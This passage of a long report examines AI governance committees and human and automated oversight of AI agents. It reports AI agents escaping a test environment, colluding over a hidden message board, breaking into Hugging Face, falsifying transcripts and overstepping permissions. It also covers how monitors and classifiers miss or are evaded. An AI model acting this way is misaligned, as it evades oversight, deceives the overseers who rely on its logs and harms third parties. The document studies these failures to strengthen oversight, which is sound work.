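| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* | OpenAI; the committee's part is unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Shelved | OpenAI; the committee's part is unknown |

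The committee might still deserve some credit for the outcomes in the last three rows. Managers who expect it to refuse a model have a reason to hold the model back themselves, like the teams at the first employer that dropped their bad ideas. But in those months OpenAI was also dealing with the break-in, a second escape from a test environment and an investigation by California's attorney general, any of which could have been reason enough.

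Some activities also have to be stopped faster than a committee can meet. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. A committee can check that such a rule exists and that staff follow it, but it can't apply the rule itself.

### Overlapping boards and borrowed staff

In a September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain counted only one director of the OpenAI nonprofit, Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July. Each runs a company that is a big enough customer for OpenAI to profile it on its website. A director on both boards may have to vote, on behalf of the nonprofit, to hold back a model and then help the company explain the lost revenue to its shareholders.

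OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general address this conflict in part. They require that only the mission count in safety decisions and that directors on both boards take yearly training in their separate duties. They also required the nonprofit to have, by late October 2026, a second director who sits only on its board. Paul Christiano's appointment, announced on 9 September, appears to meet that condition, since he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

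In a footnote to his statement on joining, Christiano also put the loss-of-control risk he was warning about at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, although he is encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members take it. If the committee clears a much more capable model next year, outsiders can reasonably ask him whether his estimate has changed, and why.

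Even with one expert, the committee has limited time because all its members are part-time. If five members each gave it one day a week, together they would do the work of one full-time person. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. The committee can ask those 200 people questions, which is a point in OpenAI's favour, but those employees work for the managers whose decisions it reviews.

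Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has its own staff to oversee the company. The agreements require the company to provide the nonprofit with people and resources at no cost, but OpenAI has not published the contract for this. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". With even three or four analysts of its own, the committee could rerun a test or read the raw logs instead of relying on a briefing.

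OpenAI's earlier board had the same difficulty, but more severely. It had the power to dismiss the chief executive, which is stronger than the power to delay a model. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back in less than a week. According to Courthouse News, Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified by video in the Musk case that "we did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed." Musk's lawyers used her testimony to argue that Altman had prevented the nonprofit from pursuing its mission, so they had an interest in presenting the board as powerless, though nobody disputes how quickly he returned.

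It is also not known whether the current committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation, which is useful but begins after the harm. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September, according to Сизов.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI names both the company and the nonprofit as defendants. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles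 out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general. A year earlier, the same office had accepted the committee's oversight as one of its conditions for the reorganisation. The lawsuit suggests that the office has since concluded this oversight was not enough.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A committee can also keep all its powers but lose influence if the company changes the rule the committee applies. Anthropic changed its rule in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

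Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the same dangerous models will arrive a little later from less careful companies, and the careful developer will have less influence over the industry. There is also a case for withdrawing a promise to pause that the company no longer expects to keep, because outsiders would otherwise plan around it.

The objection is that a rule is set in advance for exactly this situation. Under the old policy, if a colleague wanted to proceed without adequate safeguards, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could point to the pledge. Now the officer has to argue each case on its merits, and the colleague can reply that a rival is close behind. That will often be true, since the leading developers release new models every few months. Anthropic's own staff also judge how large the lead is.

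The people who apply the rule also helped change it. Under version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could object to the change but not veto it, though it can still elect directors who would restore the pledge.

Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with its newer Frontier Governance Framework. Only the first commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches a Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, but California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second. A committee that wanted to enforce the commitment to stop development, the company's strictest rule, would therefore be relying on the document with less legal force.

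### Advisers at Google and Axon

Google's external advisory council on AI ethics lasted little more than a week. Google announced its eight members in March 2019, and thousands of employees soon signed a protest against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council in early April before it had met. Because the council never reviewed a product, it is not evidence of whether outside advisers can change a company's decisions, but it does show that a council's survival can depend on whether staff accept its members.

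Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board for years, but the board could only advise. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority voted against a limited trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Axon paused the project within days, as nine members of the board were preparing to resign publicly.

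The board's vote did not stop Axon, but the resignations and the public outcry seem to have done so, at least for a time. A member can resign only once, though, and the company then chooses the replacement. Face recognition is the more encouraging case. The board published its recommendation before Axon had built a business around the product, so the company had little to lose by agreeing.

### What the federal record can show

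Some US departments missed the April 2026 deadline for OMB's minimum practices. The rules required them to stop each high-impact use that did not yet meet the practices, unless they obtained a waiver for it.

This could become the best test anywhere of whether a governance rule stops AI systems, because it sets one deadline for many organisations. Waivers are the easiest to count, because agencies publish summaries of them. Stopped systems are harder to count, because a tool may disappear from an agency's published inventory of AI uses when its contract ends or when nobody uses it. For the inventories to be useful here, agencies would need to give the reason for each retirement and report whether they continued any use after the deadline without a waiver.

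The AI Governance Boards can't order a stop, so even a long list of stopped systems would be little evidence of the boards' effect. Those stops would be due mostly to the deadline and the officials who enforced it. A board might have found the problem first, but only its minutes would show that.

### Which features go with influence

Few bodies have a public record, and they differ in almost every way that matters.

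| Body | Power | Evidence it saw | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | One director doubted that it was well informed | It dismissed Altman, who returned within a week |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Briefings from management, and answers to its questions | Two formal delays and an unknown number of informal ones |
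| Axon's ethics board | Advice only | Saw the drone trial, but not the plan for schools, in time | Axon dropped face recognition and paused the drones |
| Google's council | Advice only | None; it never met | Nothing |
| New South Wales committee | Advice only | Projects that agencies rated as risky | It wanted changes to a dozen projects |

The only formal delays in the table involved bodies with binding power, but that power is neither necessary nor enough to stop something. Axon's advisers kept face recognition off body cameras without it, and OpenAI's 2023 board, which had the most power of any body listed, could not make its decision last.

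Early access to evidence seems at least as important. Axon's board and the New South Wales committee had the most effect on projects they saw before anyone had committed to them. According to McCauley, the 2023 board did not know enough to make informed decisions. A committee that first learns of a problem from the victim of a cyberattack can only oversee the response.

There is less evidence for the other two features. None of the five is known to have had its own investigators, so the case for giving a committee staff rests on the argument about part-time members and 200 employees, not on a comparison. Publishing helped Axon's board, whose members' resignations would have had little effect in private. OpenAI's committee has no known duty to publish its decisions, and the public learned of the two delays only because Musk sued.

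These cases are also a biased sample, because people hear about a council when it collapses, when its members resign or when someone takes its company to court. The table would omit a hospital committee that quietly makes vendors fix their software, as well as one that approves everything.

Organisations could easily collect better evidence of whether councils stop anything. Once a year, a council could publish how many proposals it received, refused, changed and delayed, how many teams withdrew theirs, and one sentence on what changed during each delay. If an employer's council sees dozens of proposals a year, an auditor could also submit one with a serious flaw, such as a ranking tool that fails people with career breaks, and see whether anyone on the council found it before the vote.

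## Can people oversee systems that act on their own?

An auditor can plant a flaw in a proposal because the proposal describes what the tool will do, but an agent works out most of its steps after the council has approved it. Suppose the employer with the ranking tool asks an agent to clear out old applicant records. The agent opens files, merges duplicates, deletes records past their retention date and emails hiring managers when a date is missing. It takes thousands of steps over a weekend, and the council could not have listed them in advance.

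Ruth could judge a loan refusal in 25 minutes because it was a single decision with a file behind it. The agent's work consists of steps such as "compare two names" and "delete record 4,117". The retention rule allows that deletion and 39 others like it. But all 40 records belong to people who have complained of discrimination, so together the deletions destroy evidence in a dispute. A reviewer who checked the steps one at a time, however carefully, would approve all of them.

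According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI employees began using a model that could work for very long periods, it took unwanted actions that the company had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it and alert the user, and then let some employees use the model again.

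### Four ways to supervise an agent

An organisation can involve people before, during or after the agent's work.

| Arrangement | What the person judges | Main weakness | For the records agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One step, before it happens | Attention fades, and the steps may add up to something harmful | Thousands of requests over a weekend |
| Approve a plan or a set of permissions | The goal, and what the agent may touch | The agent may depart from the plan, and permissions may be too broad | The agent may archive records but not delete them |
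| Watch and interrupt | The run as it unfolds | Someone has to be there and keep up | A records officer follows the log and can stop the run |
| Review afterwards | The record of a finished run | Any harm has already happened | The officer checks a sample on Monday |

Approving each action gives a person the most formal control, but it may provide the least oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and an overseer. A gate is a person in the process who must approve every output, and if they routinely let everything through, no oversight takes place. An overseer stands outside the process and can correct it live, periodically from logs, or in advance by setting what the system may do.

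Approving an agent's plan and limiting its permissions protect against different things. An Anthropic employee once asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Approving the plan "set up billing access" would not have prevented this, but a rule against administrator roles would have.

### What people do with permission prompts

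The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs programs for developers. In its manual setting, it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, took the 93% approval rate as a sign that the person in the loop is no longer a meaningful safety control. The rate alone can't show that, because most commands are harmless and even a careful developer would approve nearly all of them.

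Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Marc, who has 90 seconds for each refusal, would reach his fiftieth in 75 minutes.

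The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and a developer responsible for a live database would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product. Both are reasons to doubt that the true rate is as low as 13.6%, but the decline during a session fits earlier research on automation bias and heavy workloads.

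People seem to engage more with plans than with individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design rather than a danger the user noticed. But people who often reject plans are at least reading them, which suggests that approving a plan is a better use of attention than approving its steps.

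Experienced users rely less on permission prompts. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as letting the agent work alone for longer but stepping in more often during complex tasks. They appear to have moved from approving its actions to monitoring them. The study doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and some may have interrupted simply because they changed their minds.

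Many users also turn off the approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. An employer's council might approve a coding agent on the condition that a developer confirms each command, without knowing that half the developers no longer confirm every command.

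Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams. This is a customer story from the company that sells the product, but the engineer's rule is sensible because it focuses his attention on the steps that could harm someone else.

Interviews with developers suggest that supervising agents also changes the job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which mainly discusses how the work erodes developers' sense of skill and control. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues also ran a three-month study of eight university tutors, who read logs of an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students and wrote feedback on at least five a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their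 feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they still didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. Eight tutors on one course can't represent everyone who reviews logs, but reviewers who never learn what happened to a report have less reason to write the next one carefully.

### The case for software that checks every action

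Supporters of automated monitoring propose a division of labour in which software checks every action, people handle the cases it flags, and the council decides what the agent may access.

In Anthropic's study, a second AI model checked each command before it ran. This automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it let through. Software can also look for patterns across a run. For example, it could compare the agent's deletions with a list of open complaints and find the 40 records that belong together.

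This division also gives the council a task it can do. Members can't predict how the agent will work through the records, but they can limit the possible results. They could let the agent read and archive files, forbid permanent deletion and outside email, cap the number of records it may change in a day, and name someone who can stop it. The worst result of a weekend's work would then be a muddled archive that staff can restore. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators set Claude Code's default for all users. The classifier is designed never to approve some kinds of action, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination.

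Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a setting. Those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

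Anthropic doesn't claim that the software can replace a careful person. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How many alerts can people handle?

Whether people can handle the flagged cases depends on how many there are. Suppose an organisation's agents take 2,000 actions an hour and the monitor flags 1% of them. If each of those 20 flags takes five minutes to review, every hour the agents run creates 100 minutes of work, so one person falls 40 minutes further behind each hour. If the agents run day and night, the organisation needs 40 hours of review a day, or five people working eight hours without a break.

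Reviewers would spend nearly all of that time on false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those. The agents then take a harmful action about once every five hours, and only 0.18 of the monitor's 20 flags an hour are real, or about one in 111. A reviewer would spend more than nine hours checking flags to find each real one, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare.

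An organisation can set a stricter threshold for flagging actions. If the monitor flags only 0.1% of actions, the reviewer gets two flags an hour, which take ten minutes in total to review. The monitor will probably miss more harmful actions, though. If it catches 70% of them, about one flag in 14 is real, which should keep the reviewer more alert. But a harmful action gets past the monitor every 17 hours instead of every 50. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how much residual risk to accept, so the council should approve it or at least see it.

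Another way is to send most blocked actions back to the agent instead of to a person. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a test of 10,000. At 2,000 actions an hour that would be eight wrong blocks, but the agent can usually just try again without involving a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This leaves people with much less to review, but a blocked agent may also look for a way around the block. Anthropic instructs the agent not to do so, and the limit on blocks is there in case it does.

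### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested each part of this division of labour. OpenAI was running agents through a hacking test it had designed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes the warnings in order.

| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
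| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a run of the hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
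| 11–13 July | No alert that OpenAI has reported | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity, and staff connected it to Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

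The decision on 27 June is the hardest to explain away, because the software had flagged the activity. People traced the flag to its source and let the run continue. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computer systems, so the responders may have thought the activity was normal. They had also identified the message board, yet OpenAI says that neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge eight days later. People at the company had this knowledge in late May and again in June, but it did not reach the leadership.

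The monitors best suited to the problem in the Hugging Face incident were OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI had concentrated them on employees' use of coding agents and on its main training runs, and *Not For Private Gain* quotes the company as saying they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". For these evaluations, OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. That was a good reason to remove the filters, but monitors that only observe would not have distorted the measurement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

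Reviewing what AI agents have done on a large scale already depends on software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, all of them extremely long. Even if each had worked ten hours a day, they would have had only about eight minutes per transcript, so they gave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

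Oversight also depends on an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but anyone who relies on logs should know which copy the agent could access.

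OpenAI could redact non-public information from the outside report, and the investigators state that the redactions hid nothing else important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. OpenAI is therefore the only source for who noticed what and who let the run continue.

### Wider monitoring, paused training and safety cases

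OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. Staff had reported that everything from that model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down too.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. It said that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The August measures were not enough, and it had to pause again in September.

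OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it monitors any use with tools. Simple detectors run continuously and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, which alert staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company short of computing power will be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

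OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the response to a serious alert could take an hour. That is far shorter than the seven days between the end of the break-in and its discovery, but agents can do a lot in an hour. The 70,000 messages over about five days average more than 500 an hour. OpenAI is therefore also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

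The 30-minute limit on ruling out a false alarm might have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders had traced the alert to real activity, so they could not have called it false, and the rule would have required a pause if the alert had received the highest priority. OpenAI is still writing the criteria for that priority. It is also still deciding who has the right to stop an activity, which suggests that the on-call staff may not have been sure who did.

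OpenAI claims in its technical report that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is better evidence that the monitors would catch a similar incident than a new kind.

Pausing a run after an alarm is a late remedy. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, in which developers argue that a run is safe before starting it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. A safety case would matter most before a large training run, because the run produces abilities that nobody has tested yet.

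A safety case for the July hacking test might have rested on the claim that no agent could do harm outside the test without someone stopping it in time. That claim needs support from several others:

- the agents cannot reach the internet;
- monitors cover every run in which agents use tools;
- staff will stop a run when a serious alert turns out to be real.

By the end of June, OpenAI had evidence against all of these claims. A team had seen agents on the internet, the chain-of-thought monitors were not covering the test, and staff had let a run continue after a real alert. But different people knew about each of these facts. A document that listed the claims and named a person responsible for the evidence behind each one would have given someone a reason to ask for all three pieces of evidence.

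A developer's safety case, like any self-assessment, may leave out unfavorable observations, so the reviewer needs to be able to ask staff directly for evidence against the safety case's claims.

### When the monitor has the agent's blind spots

A monitor is often an AI model too, sometimes from the same developer as the agent, and critics worry that both will make the same mistakes. If both treat a vague instruction as permission for a drastic step, the agent will take it and the monitor will allow it. Anthropic found something close to this in its own classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

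The agents in the Hugging Face incident also adopted goals from one another's messages, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that the action was probably not allowed. The same messages might also have swayed a monitor that read them.

Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received that material. Chain-of-thought monitoring instead examines the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a bad intention when its actions look harmless. Designers can also set limits that don't depend on a model the agent might persuade, such as denying it permission to delete records.

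Outsiders can also search for the blind spots. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower, but tests can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

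A human reviewer may miss the same dangerous commands that an automated classifier misses. In Anthropic's study, the classifier let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. If the human testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of these. They refused six, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

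An organisation can measure this overlap with planted errors, as it can for a single reviewer. It would add harmful actions to the agents' work in a safe copy of the system and count how many get past the monitor and the person together. In Anthropic's study, 110 of 1,053 got past, or about one in ten.
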